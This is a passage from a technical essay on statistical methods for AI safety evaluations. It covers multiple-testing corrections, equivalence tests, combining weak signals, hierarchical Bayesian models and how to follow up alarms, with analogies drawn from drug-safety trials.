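| 10 | 0.5% | 50% | 1.70 times |
| 20 | 0.25% | 41% | 1.90 times |
| 40 | 0.125% | 34% | 2.11 times |
| 212 | 0.024% | 19% | 2.60 times |

The required sample grows slowly with the number of comparisons, so enlarging an automated test to compensate is often practical. Doubling the number of prompts mostly takes more computing time, provided that someone can write enough good ones. A study in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without a model would need twice as many volunteers. A team that wants 95% power and a correction for 40 comparisons needs about three times the sample that gives 80% power without the correction.

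Kotawala applied the formula to five small open models on four benchmarks, which gives 40 pairwise comparisons. Eleven of them had too few questions for 80% power at a gap of the observed size, and correction raised that to 14. The original 11 included all seven gaps of 2 percentage points or less, and two of the three additions were gaps of between 2 and 5 points. Correction therefore matters most for small and medium gaps, which is also where early signs of a danger are likely to be.

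In the invented suite, the Bonferroni cut-off for twenty tests lowers each biological test's power from 60% to 18%, if scores are normally distributed. The developer can recover some of this power without a larger sample by dividing the 5% unequally, because the correction works for any shares that add up to 5%. Suppose the three biological tests share 4% and the other seventeen share 1%. The chance that at least one biological test detects the danger is then 76%, compared with 45% under equal shares. In the other domains, a test that also had 60% power before correction would detect a real danger 9% of the time instead of 18%. The developer also has to set the shares before it sees any results, and so has to decide openly which dangers it considers worst.

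Making fewer comparisons does not reduce statistical power. According to ICH E9, an international guideline on clinical trial statistics published by the FDA (the US drug regulator), it is sometimes better to avoid multiple comparisons than to correct for them, for instance by naming one key outcome in advance or combining repeated measurements into a single summary. Model evaluators can do the same by marking one version of each safety test as primary.

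### Several models on the same questions

Developers often compare several models or snapshots on one small test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* uses simulations to give advice for this case. It comes with a free program, evalstats, that chooses a correction automatically. The simulations covered pass–fail results, scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. Between 3 and 20 models answered the same items, and either all the models were equally good or some were better by a small or moderate amount. The paper compared eleven approaches, including no correction, with 500 runs for each combination of conditions.

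| Correction | Chance of any false alarm (pass–fail) | Chance of separating the best model from all others (pass–fail) | Chance of any false alarm (0–1 scores) | Chance of separating the best model from all others (0–1 scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
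| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

Shaffer's method improves on Holm's by using the fact that if model A differs from model B, model C can't be equal to both. With three models, once the first pair has been found to differ at 0.05/3, at most one of the two remaining pairs can be truly equal, so the team can test both at the full 5% instead of testing the next one at 2.5%, as in Holm's method. The Romano–Wolf method accounts for the correlation between comparisons by repeatedly resampling the data to estimate how large the biggest difference tends to be by chance.

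The paper recommends Romano–Wolf for tests of at least 30 items and Shaffer for smaller ones. Romano–Wolf was unreliable on very small samples, with a 7.8% chance of a false alarm on ten items from real benchmarks. For confidence intervals that should all be correct at once, the paper recommends Šidák, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni (a cut-off of 0.512% instead of 0.5% for ten comparisons).

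The paper makes an exception when any model in the comparison has fewer than five instances of the rarer outcome, and recommends Shaffer for every pair. In safety tests, harmful answers are often that rare. On the 300 election prompts in Anthropic's September system card, no model seems to have failed more than once, so Romano–Wolf would be a poor choice there even though the sample is ten times the usual minimum.

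The methods that control the family-wise error rate differ by at most 2.3 percentage points of power in the table. Benjamini–Hochberg detects more because it controls a different error rate, and the paper includes it only for reference. A team would usually gain more power by adding items or dropping comparisons than by changing its correction.

Correcting for the number of tests does not fix a p-value that was wrong to begin with. Kotawala compared the nine pairs of neighbouring models in a top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. Four pairs lacked enough questions for 80% power, with or without Bonferroni correction. Allowing for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects raised that number to six, and for one pair it raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621.

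*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found that biased AI judges can also cause far too many false alarms when tests are run directly on their scores. With ratings from 1 to 5, the risk was highest when the judge's agreement with humans was 0.80 to 0.90 on common measures, which researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge produces small standard errors, which make even a slight bias look significant. The paper recommends having people score a random subset and using their scores to correct the judge's.

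### The dispute over correcting safety results

Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss, and many researchers think that is a bad trade in safety testing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends lenient corrections because strict ones such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. It also recommends publishing both raw and corrected p-values, along with each effect's size and confidence interval. It recommends 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase in what a person can do.

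The ICH E9 guideline takes a similar position on drug safety. Because the range of possible side effects is very large and some can't be foreseen, it says researchers can use p-values as a "flagging device" across many safety measurements to pick out differences that deserve more attention. If they run formal tests, a correction is appropriate, but a missed side effect "is usually of more concern" than a false alarm. The guideline also advises care in interpreting uncorrected significant results.

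Drug companies' incentives strengthen the case for treating benefits and harms differently. A company wants its drug's benefit to be significant, so correcting that result works against the company and protects patients. *Multiple Testing Problems in Pharmaceutical Statistics* (2010) warns that testing many hypotheses without correction can lead to the approval of an ineffective treatment. But the company also wants any harms to be non-significant, which correction makes more likely. An AI developer has the same incentives, and correcting its safety results as strictly as its claims of improvement makes signs of harm easier to dismiss.

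The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman goes much further and opposes routine correction altogether in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) calls his the clearest objection to the practice. His first argument is that the risk of wrongly rejecting one particular true hypothesis is 5% "whether one or one billion are examined". He describes correction as an insurance policy against such mistakes that makes researchers miss more real effects. His second argument is that routine correction assumes a "universal null hypothesis", in which chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe. He thinks that assumption undermines science, which is based on the premise that nature follows regular laws.

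The second argument is weaker for AI tests than for epidemiology. Chance is a sensible first explanation for a small gap between two scores, because a model that generates its answers with some randomness can score differently each time. Chandrahas notes that one model's scores can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. The first argument resembles Rubin's about the green jelly beans and has the same limit, since a developer looking through twenty results for alarms hasn't named a hypothesis in advance.

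Frane also disputes that correction is relevant only if every null hypothesis is true. One critic had compared correction to a doctor ordering twenty laboratory tests and learning only that some are abnormal. Frane replies that this describes a single overall test, whereas the Bonferroni method gives a separate result for each hypothesis.

In *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking*, Greenland (2021) describes simple Bonferroni corrections as biased towards the null hypothesis, but considers it unjustifiable either to condemn all corrections or to demand them in almost every analysis. His title lists the costs of errors as an essential consideration, and they are also essential when choosing a decision rule for an evaluation suite.

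The best argument for correcting safety results is that each false alarm takes staff time and makes the next alarm less credible. Suppose 5% of models have the biological danger in the invented suite. Then 39% of the alarms from one biological test are true at a 5% cut-off, compared with 79% at the Bonferroni cut-off for twenty tests. But at the Bonferroni cut-off, the test would detect fewer than a third as many dangerous models.

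How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. A team can tolerate being wrong more often than right if an alarm leads to two days of extra testing, but not if it leads straight to a cancelled launch. This suggests using raw p-values to decide what to investigate and corrected ones to decide what to announce as established. The false discovery rate for an investigation also needn't be 5%. A team willing to have a fifth of its alarms turn out false could run Benjamini–Hochberg at 20%, which flags seven of the ten results, one more than uncorrected testing.

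A simple way to report both kinds of evidence is to multiply each p-value by the number of tests, without capping the product at 1. *Dealing with multiple testing* does this for ten characteristics of patients in a cancer drug trial, where the p-value of 0.525 for a blood protein becomes 5.25. The product is the expected number of results at least that extreme if every null hypothesis is true. For the sixth result in the example, it is 0.41, so a safety committee can still see the alarm but also see that it could easily be due to chance.

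### Why "not significant" does not mean safe

A non-significant result means the data are reasonably compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a dangerous one. Suppose an old model gives harmful answers to 8 of 1,000 prompts and a new model to 15 of another 1,000. The increase is 0.7 percentage points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.07. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 1.48 points, so the rate of harmful answers may have stayed the same or almost tripled.

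Treating a non-significant difference as proof of safety is a bigger mistake after correction, because correction makes more differences non-significant. A developer who did so could clear almost any model by running enough tests. In the ten-test example, Bonferroni correction reduces the alarms from six to two, but the four results it removes are no more reassuring than before.

To support a claim of safety, the developer needs to reverse the burden of proof. It first sets a margin, the largest increase in harm it would accept, and then tries to reject the null hypothesis that the true increase is at least that large. An equivalence test does this in both directions with two one-sided tests, one to rule out an increase as large as the margin and one to rule out an equally large decrease. The models count as equivalent only if both tests reject their null hypotheses at the 5% level. This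 happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero, which is the rule Gringras registered for his study of scaffolds.

Usually only an increase in harm matters for safety, so the developer can run just the first test, called a non-inferiority test. The table shows four possible results with a margin of 0.5 percentage points.

| Prompts per model | Harmful answers: old model, new model | Increase in percentage points (90% interval) | Significant increase? | Shown to be below the margin? |
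|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8, 15 | 0.70 (−0.08 to 1.48) | No | No |
| 10,000 | 100, 102 | 0.02 (−0.21 to 0.25) | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 100, 160 | 0.60 (0.34 to 0.86) | Yes | No |
| 40,000 | 400, 480 | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.32) | Yes | Yes |

Neither of the first two tests shows a significant increase, but only the second supports a claim that the new model is acceptably safe. In the last row, the new model is measurably worse, but by an amount the developer had already decided to accept. The public might not accept that amount, which is a reason to publish the margin.

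Such evidence takes large samples when harm is rare. If both models' true rate of harmful answers is 1%, the developer needs about 4,900 independent prompts per model for an 80% chance of showing that the increase is below 0.5 percentage points, and about 8,600 for a 95% chance. A wider margin would require fewer prompts, so the developer has to set it before seeing the results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence tests for non-significant results, with policy-relevant limits set in advance. The ICH guideline favors confidence intervals over hypothesis tests when researchers want to show that a drug causes no unacceptable harm, because the width of the interval makes it obvious how imprecise the estimate is.

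Careless testing is more dangerous when the aim is to show that two models don't differ than in an ordinary comparison. The guideline warns that including patients who didn't follow the trial's instructions tends to shrink a drug's apparent effect. That is cautious when researchers want to show a difference, but it can help them show that there isn't one. In a model evaluation, counting crashed runs or unreadable answers as harmless could likewise make two models look alike. The developer should also check that the test can detect a model known to be dangerous.

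With a margin of 0.5 points, harm could also grow by 4 points over eight releases without any model failing, so the fixed older reference model is needed here too.

A developer that claims its model is safe in every domain doesn't have to correct for the number of domains, because it is using an intersection-union test. If it instead claims safety only in the domains where the model happened to pass, it needs a correction such as Holm's, applied to the p-values from the non-inferiority tests. Without one, a model exactly at the margin in each of twenty domains will pass one of them by chance on average.

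### Choosing a correction

The right correction depends on what the developer plans to say or do with the results. ICH E9 asks researchers to state their choice in the analysis plan, and to explain why if they decide not to correct. When the tests measure related things, an alternative to correction is a hierarchical model, which estimates all the effects together.

| Purpose | Correction | What to do |
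|---|---|---|
| Screening for danger, where an alarm leads to a closer look | None for the gravest dangers; Benjamini–Hochberg for the rest if there are too many alarms to investigate | Publish raw p-values with the number of tests |
| Claiming that a model is better than another | Holm across every comparison that could have produced the claim; Shaffer or Romano–Wolf for several models on the same questions | Give the size of the improvement and its interval |
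| Claiming that a model is safe in every domain | None for the number of domains | Show that the increase in harm is below a preset margin in each one |
| Claiming that a model is safe in the domains where it passed | Holm, applied to the non-inferiority tests | List the domains where it did not pass |

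## Detecting a pattern across many weak results

Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor on eight independent safety tests, and every test gives a p-value of 0.15 in the direction of more harm. Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.00625 or less, and the most lenient Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off is 0.05, so neither method flags any of the results. The same would be true of eighty such results, because both methods only check whether individual p-values are small enough and don't account for the results all pointing toward more harm.

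### Combining the p-values

Ronald Fisher's method turns all the p-values into one statistic. If the new model is no worse, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Minus twice its natural logarithm then follows a known curve, the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose average is 2. For independent tests, the sum

X = −2 × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*₈)

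follows the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per test, or 16 in all. The logarithm of 0.15 is −1.897, so X is 2 × 8 × 1.897, or 30.4. A model that is no worse averages 16 and reaches 30.4 only 1.6% of the time, so the combined p-value is 0.016. The p-values must be one-sided, or the method would add large improvements to large declines as if both were signs of harm.

An alternative, Stouffer's method, converts each p-value to a number of standard errors and adds these up. A one-sided p-value of 0.15 means a result 1.04 standard errors worse than no change. The sum of eight such independent results has a standard error of √8, so the combined result is 8 × 1.04/√8, or 2.9 standard errors worse than no change. The two methods are sensitive to different patterns.

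| Eight one-sided p-values | Alarm under Bonferroni? | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.15 | No | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| One 0.0001, seven 0.5 | Yes | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Four 0.15, four 0.85 | No | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Stouffer's method is better at detecting a small shift across all the results, while Fisher's is more sensitive to a single extreme result. The team should state in the plan which method it will use.

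Stouffer's method is a form of the equally weighted score, so it also misses many dangers concentrated in a few tests. If a real change worsens the result on one of eight tests by three standard errors and leaves the rest alone, Stouffer's combined result is significant at the 5% level 28% of the time, while at least one test passes the Bonferroni cut-off 71% of the time. Stouffer's method does better when the change worsens all eight results by one standard error, detecting it 88% of the time, compared with 43% for Bonferroni.

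Combining results within each domain is a reasonable compromise. The invented suite has six domains, so computing one Stouffer score per domain reduces the number of comparisons from twenty to six. After Bonferroni correction for six comparisons, the combined biological score detects the danger 81% of the time. If the developer instead runs all twenty tests separately and corrects for twenty, at least one of the three biological tests detects it 45% of the time.

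### Counting how many measures got worse

The sign test uses only the direction of each change. Suppose 14 of 16 safety measures are worse than in the previous model. If the measures were independent and each was equally likely to improve or decline, all 65,536 possible patterns would be equally probable. Of these, 120 have 14 declines, 16 have 15, and one has 16, so the probability of at least 14 declines is 137/65,536, or 0.2%. Even 12 or more declines would be unusual, with a probability of 3.8%.

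The test ignores the size of each change, so a single extreme score has little effect on the result, but the test can also miss a large change on one evaluation. A team can exclude any ties and apply it to a published table that gives no standard errors.

The assumption that each measure is equally likely to move either way can fail even when the new model is as safe as the previous one. If the developer chose the previous model's final version partly for its good safety scores, some of those scores were probably better than they should have been by chance. An equally safe successor will then look worse on more than half the measures. New test software or a stricter AI judge can also shift every measure at once.

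### When tests move together

Both methods treat each test as independent evidence. If the eight tests were exact copies of one test, the correct combined p-value would still be 0.15, but Fisher's formula would give 0.016. With a 5% cut-off, Fisher's method raises a false alarm on such copies 19% of the time.

The sign test can be even further off. Suppose the changes in 16 measures are normally distributed around zero and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. The number of declines is then equally likely to be any value from 0 to 16, so the probability of 14 or more is 3/17, or about 18%. The sign test would give 0.2%, because it treats the measures as independent.

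Shared questions are one cause of such correlation. Anthropic found that the scores of different frontier models on individual questions correlate at between 0.3 and 0.7. Even in a question-by-question comparison, a question that only the new model happens to get wrong worsens its result on every measure that includes the question.

In 1975, the statistician Morton Brown published an adjustment to Fisher's method for correlated tests. Correlation leaves the average of X at 16 but makes extreme values more common, so Brown compares X with a stretched chi-squared distribution that has fewer degrees of freedom. If X has mean M and variance V, the stretch factor is V/(2M) and the degrees of freedom are 2M²/V.

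For eight independent tests, V is 4 per test, or 32 in total. If the tests are correlated, each of the 28 pairs of one-sided tests adds about 2 × ρ × (3.25 + 0.75ρ) to V, where ρ is the pair's correlation. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, V is 133.5, so the stretch is 4.17 and there are 3.8 degrees of freedom. The team divides 30.4 by 4.17 and looks up the result, 7.3, on the new distribution.

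| Correlation between every pair of tests | Stretch | Degrees of freedom | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 2.19 | 7.3 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 4.17 | 3.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 5.62 | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.15 |

A correlation of only 0.2 raises the combined p-value above the usual 5% cut-off. Brown's method therefore needs a good estimate of the correlation between the tests' errors, which is also needed to calculate an effective number of tests and is hard to obtain.

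Resampling accounts for the correlation between measures without having to estimate it. Suppose both models went through the same sixteen scenarios, and several measures score each conversation. The team tosses a coin for each scenario and, on heads, swaps all of the two models' scores for that scenario. It then recalculates the combined statistic and repeats the process thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. Because each scenario's scores move together, the shuffled data keep their correlation, and eight copies of one test with a p-value of 0.15 would correctly give a combined p-value of about 0.15.

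When the tests share no scenarios, a developer can run the whole suite ten times on each model and shuffle the model labels on the complete runs. This accounts for randomness in the answers but not for an unlucky choice of questions, because every run uses the same questions. Neither kind of shuffling can remove a judge's bias for or against one model's writing style.

### Letting results inform one another

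Fisher's method and the sign test give one result for a whole group of tests, whereas a hierarchical Bayesian model gives an estimate for each test and uses the other tests to improve it. Bayesian methods start with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible value is before the data come in, and use the data to update it to a posterior, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. "Hierarchical" means that the model has levels, with tests grouped into domains and domains grouped into the suite.

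Suppose two domains have five tests each, and each test measures the increase in harmful answers with a standard error of 1 percentage point. In domain A, the measured increase is 1.2 points on all five tests. In domain B, it is 2.5 points on one test and zero on the others. In the model, true changes within a domain vary around the domain's average with a standard deviation of τ, here 0.5 points, and domain averages vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point.

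The model first estimates each domain's average. The raw averages are 1.2 and 0.5. Five noisy tests can't fix an average exactly, so the model moves both a fifth of the way towards zero, to 0.96 and 0.40. It then estimates each test by weighting the test's own result *y* against the domain average μ, according to how precise each one is:

estimate = (*y*/*s*² + μ/τ²) / (1/*s*² + 1/τ²),

where *s* is the standard error. With *s* at 1 and τ at 0.5, the test's own result gets a fifth of the weight and the domain average gets the rest. Each test in domain A ends at 1.01, close to where it started. The lone result in domain B falls from 2.5 to 0.82. Statisticians call this movement shrinkage.

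| Result | Raw one-sided p-value | Estimate if τ is 0.5 (probability of a real increase) | Estimate if τ is 2 (probability of a real increase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each test in domain A, +1.2 points | 0.12 | 1.01 (96%) | 1.08 (88%) |
| The lone result in domain B, +2.5 points | 0.006 | 0.82 (92%) | 2.05 (99%) |

The last column shows how much the estimates depend on τ. If true changes can differ widely within a domain, the other tests in that domain provide little information about any one test, and the isolated extreme result keeps most of its size. In practice, software estimates τ from the data and a prior, but a handful of tests provides little information about τ.

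*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, applies this approach to AI evaluation and provides software for fitting the models. The framework nests repeated attempts within questions, questions within benchmarks, and benchmarks within domains such as coding and reasoning, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another. It is designed partly for agent tests so expensive that an evaluator may have fewer than twenty results.

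The hierarchical model also keeps the domain with the most questions from dominating the overall score. In their worked example of a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them are reasoning questions, while the hierarchical model estimates overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two domains. In a safety suite, a simple average would likewise let a huge automated test outweigh a small, expensive one.

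With samples of that size, the hierarchical model hardly changes comparisons between AI models. Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks and found clear gaps on the same two whether they used ordinary tests or the hierarchical model. They don't show how often the framework would detect a real danger in a small safety suite. Drug safety researchers have studied that problem for longer.

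### The model for drug side effects

A clinical trial may record dozens of side effects, most too rare to give a significant result. Berry and Berry (2004), in *Accounting for multiplicities in assessing drug safety*, analyze side effects at three levels: the individual side effect, its body system, and all body systems together. Increases in several side effects within one body system count as stronger evidence than the same number of increases scattered across systems. The model also allows some probability that the drug has exactly no effect on a given symptom.

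Statisticians often illustrate this problem with a vaccine trial in 296 young children. One group received a single vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. The control group received the first three together and the chickenpox vaccine six weeks later. Researchers compared forty side effects in eight body systems over the six weeks after the combined vaccine and the six weeks after the separate chickenpox vaccine. Four were significantly more common with the combined vaccine at the 5% level. The smallest p-value, 0.0025 for irritability, is twice the Bonferroni cut-off for forty tests.

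Grieve, in *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance*, a set of lecture slides, gives the model's results. Here are some of them.

| Side effect | Combined vaccine (148 children) | Control (132 children) | p-value | Probability that the vaccine raised the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritability | 75 | 43 | 0.0025 | 98% |
| Rash | 13 | 3 | 0.021 | 58% |
| Diarrhoea | 24 | 10 | 0.029 | 52% |
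| Measles-like rash | 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 33% |
| Fatigue | 57 | 40 | 0.17 | 44% |
| Crying | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 34% |
| Eczema | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Constipation | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3% |

Irritability still looks like a real effect, but the evidence for the measles-like rash becomes much weaker because the results for other skin problems are inconsistent. Fatigue has an unremarkable p-value, yet its probability of being a real effect is higher than the rash's because all five side effects in its group, which includes fever and malaise, were more common with the combined vaccine.

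Interpreting such output is partly a matter of taste. Grieve sees strong evidence only for irritability, but Murua and Nembot-Simo (2018) write in *Approximate posterior inference for multiple testing* that Berry and Berry's analysis also picks out diarrhoea.

Simulations can show whether borrowing between side effects improves error rates, because the researcher knows which effects are real. In an unpublished conference paper, *A Comparison of Some Methods for Detection of Safety Signals*, Carragher (2015) simulated trials with 450 patients in each group and 45 side effects, nine of them real. The figures below are totals over 500 trials, which contained 4,500 real effects.

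| Method | Real effects missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 126 | 682 |
| Bonferroni | 1,242 | 12 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 478 | 114 |
| Double false discovery rate, which uses the body systems | 183 | 72 |
| Berry and Berry's model | 197 | 9 |
| The same model without the "exactly no effect" option | 8 | 582 |

Berry and Berry's model missed less than a sixth as many real effects as Bonferroni did, with slightly fewer false alarms. But the simulation favoured the model, because Carragher put seven of the nine real effects in one body system and the other two together in another, and set the remaining 36 effects to exactly zero, as the model allows. The methods differed less when he simulated unrelated side effects. The double false discovery rate, a non-Bayesian method that also groups effects by body system, did nearly as well, so much of the gain seems to come from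 using the groups at all.

### Whether such models can replace corrections

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that researchers who fit a hierarchical model usually don't need to correct for multiple comparisons. A standard correction leaves each estimate unchanged and widens the interval around it. A hierarchical model moves the estimates towards one another, which shrinks large differences that are mostly noise and makes them less likely to be mistaken for findings. They also doubt that it is so important to avoid wrongly rejecting the usual null hypothesis, since in social science a true difference is almost never exactly zero. They worry more about getting the direction of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size.

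A simulation compared ordinary significance tests with a hierarchical model, using data modelled on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. The true effects differed little between schools, and the noise was large. Over 1,000 simulations, ordinary tests found at least one significant difference between schools 47% of the time, compared with 5% for the hierarchical model. Of the significant differences, 63% had the right sign with ordinary tests and 89% with the hierarchical model.

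A hierarchical model can also strengthen a finding when separate results agree. In a trial of support for premature babies at eight sites, the program seemed to help the lighter babies at every site. Bonferroni correction across the sites widened the intervals so much that four of them included zero. None of the hierarchical model's intervals came close to zero, because the model estimated each site's effect partly from the similar results at the other sites.

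HiBayES similarly claims that no correction is necessary because one model estimates everything at once, but the protection against false alarms comes from shrinkage. A model that estimated twenty tests together without any shrinkage would return the raw results, with the original 64% chance of a false alarm.

The main objection is that the answer depends on how the results are grouped. In the vaccine trial, crying, eczema and constipation each had two cases against none. Crying got a probability of 34% because it was grouped with irritability, while the other two got 4% or less. That is sensible if crying and irritability have a common cause. But as with families, a developer who chooses the groups after seeing the results can make a worrying result look weaker. Gelman and colleagues accept that results from very different domains need a more careful model. Shrinkage is reasonable only when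 there is no prior reason to expect one result in a group to be larger than another. A shared subject such as biology isn't enough to meet that condition, for example when one evaluation is a long simulated attack and the other is a multiple-choice quiz.

The choice of prior creates a similar difficulty. Carragher's last two rows come from models that differ only in whether an effect can be exactly zero, yet one produced 9 false alarms and the other 582. In HiBayES's two-domain example, the prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points for scores near 50%. The measured gap between coding and reasoning was 37 points. That example had thousands of questions, which easily outweighed the prior. Twenty results from an expensive agent test would counter it much less effectively, and the model might pull a truly exceptional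 score towards the others.

Luettgau and colleagues reply that using a prior at least opens the analyst's assumptions to criticism, and they recommend checking what results the prior implies before using it. This answers the objection that priors are arbitrary better than it answers the practical worry. For a safety suite, the team should fix the groups and the prior in advance, then repeat the analysis with a wider prior and publish both results. If an isolated biological alarm disappears only under the narrow prior, the data have not ruled it out.

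Their advice on showing equivalence is less safe. They count two models as equivalent if one's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. But a model that gives one harmful answer to twenty prompts has an interval from nearly 0% to about 21%, and the interval of almost any well-measured model would fit inside that. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) instead calculates the probability that two systems are practically equivalent, which suits a safety claim better if the margin is set in advance.

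### What a combined signal tells a safety committee

A significant result from Fisher's method is evidence that the new model is worse on at least one test, but it doesn't identify which test or show that the change is large enough to matter. The overall test that Mandujano Reyes recommends running before any pairwise comparisons has the same limit. On his six small models, it gave a p-value of about 0.0005, which is strong evidence that the models were not all equally good, but only the later pairwise tests could show which ones differed.

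A combined signal also doesn't reveal its cause. In the vaccine trial, 31 of the 40 side effects had a higher rate with the combined vaccine. The sign test would give a 0.03% probability of this happening by chance, which is too low because one sick child may have several symptoms. Even a real pattern wouldn't show that the chickenpox component was to blame, because the children in the combined group had just received all four vaccines, while the control group had received three of them six weeks earlier.

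A model that follows long instructions better will probably score a little higher on tests of biology, hacking and AI research, even if nobody trained it in any of them. The developer can check whether scores rose as much on harmless tasks of similar length and difficulty. If they did, the model has become more capable in general, and whether that is dangerous depends on how close it now is to each capability threshold. If scores rose only on the dangerous tasks, the developer has more reason to suspect a specific change in training.

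The committee's options depend on whether the pattern appears in one domain or across the whole suite. A consistent shift across the biological tests is a reason to examine biology and perhaps tighten its safeguards in the meantime. A shift across the whole suite doesn't identify a domain to examine, so the easiest first step is to rerun the old and new models together with the same software and judge.

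## Following up a result that raises an alarm

An alarm from one test or from a pattern across many has three possible explanations: the test is faulty, the result is due to chance, or the danger is real. A team that waits until after the alarm to decide how to tell these apart, with a launch date approaching, can easily settle on whichever explanation lets the launch go ahead. The team should therefore write the follow-up procedure into its plan before testing starts.

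### The steps

The team first looks for faults in the test. They read the raw answers, check that the scoring program or AI judge interpreted them correctly, and run an older model through the same software to see whether its score has changed since the last release. Almost every test has some flaw, so a flaw should cancel an alarm only if it could have produced the result. The simplest way to check is to repair the flaw and score the answers again. The alarm stands if the score is still over the cut-off.

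The team should next rerun the test on new questions or tasks of the same kind and difficulty. Reusing the old ones can't correct for an unlucky choice of questions or for answers that leaked into the training data. The team should also decide in advance how many reruns to do.

New test items still share the original test's format, judge and software, so the team also needs a different kind of evidence. If a multiple-choice virology test raised the alarm, experts could work with the model on a long planning task. For an automated hacking test, they could check whether the model can break into a real, well-defended program.

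The team has to set a deadline for the investigation when the alarm occurs. Without one, the investigation can continue until after the release, which has the same effect as dismissing the alarm. The team also has to plan what to do if the evidence is still mixed at the deadline. The cautious default is to add safeguards as if the danger were real and relax them if later evidence shows that the alarm was false.

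Finally, the team records the original result, every check and rerun, the decision, who made it and why. The reason matters most at the next release. If the team dismissed a high score because the test was unrealistic, it would be inconsistent to treat a low score on the same test as reassuring.

### How much a rerun can tell

Suppose that, before any testing, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous in a particular domain, and that the test has a 5% false alarm rate and 60% power, like the biological tests in the invented suite. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. The test raises an alarm for 60 of the dangerous models and 45 of the harmless ones, so a model that triggers an alarm has a 57% chance (60/105) of being dangerous.

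Suppose the team reruns the test, and the rerun's errors are independent of the first run's. Of the 60 dangerous models, 36 raise a second alarm, as do an average of 2.25 of the 45 harmless ones. A model that raises two alarms therefore has a 94% chance of being dangerous. The other 24 dangerous models and 42.75 harmless ones pass the rerun. Passing lowers the chance of danger from 57% to 36%, which is still more than three times the chance before the first test.

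An alarm is stronger evidence than a clean result, so one clean rerun does not cancel it. Dangerous models raise an alarm 60% of the time and harmless ones 5% of the time, so an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 12. A clean result, which occurs 40% of the time with dangerous models and 95% with harmless ones, multiplies those odds by only 0.42. It takes three clean reruns to bring the chance of danger back below 10%.

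The last column of the table applies the same comparison of expected losses used to choose a decision rule. Acting on the alarm has the lower expected loss if a missed danger is worse than a false alarm by at least the factor shown.

| Results so far | Chance that the model is dangerous | Acting is cheaper if a missed danger is worse by a factor of at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9 |
| One alarm | 57% | 0.75 |
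| Two alarms | 94% | 0.06 |
| One alarm, one clean rerun | 36% | 1.8 |
| One alarm, two clean reruns | 19% | 4.2 |
| One alarm, three clean reruns | 9% | 10 |

Lifting all restrictions after one clean rerun makes sense only if missing a real danger is less than twice as bad as delaying a harmless model, and few people would accept that ratio for biological weapons.

The same arithmetic applies when only one of the three biological tests in the invented suite raises an alarm. If the tests' errors are independent, the other two count as two clean reruns, which leaves a 19% chance of danger. The seventeen tests in other domains don't affect the calculation because they carry no information about biology.

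One large rerun is better than several small ones. If scores are normally distributed, a rerun with three times as many questions would have about 95% power at the same false-alarm rate. A clean result on that rerun would lower the chance of danger from 57% to 7%.

All these figures assume that the rerun's errors are independent of the first run's. Suppose instead that the team reuses the old questions, some of which are flawed, and that half of the harmless models that raised one alarm therefore raise another. If dangerous models still raise an alarm 60% of the time, the rerun provides almost no information. A second alarm increases the chance of danger from 57% to 62%, and a clean rerun lowers it to 52%.

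### Why the second result is usually smaller

Teams investigate results because they are extreme, and extreme results are usually partly due to luck. The luck doesn't carry over to a new run, so the second result tends to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it occurs even when the danger is real. Hierarchical models shrink extreme estimates for the same reason.

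If scores are normally distributed and the test has 60% power, the dangerous model's true increase in harm is about 1.9 standard errors, slightly above the cut-off of 1.645. Results vary around this value from run to run, but only those above the cut-off raise an alarm, and these average 2.5 standard errors. Reruns are not selected this way, so they average 1.9.

| | Dangerous model | Harmless model |
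|---|---|---|
| True increase, in standard errors | 1.9 | 0 |
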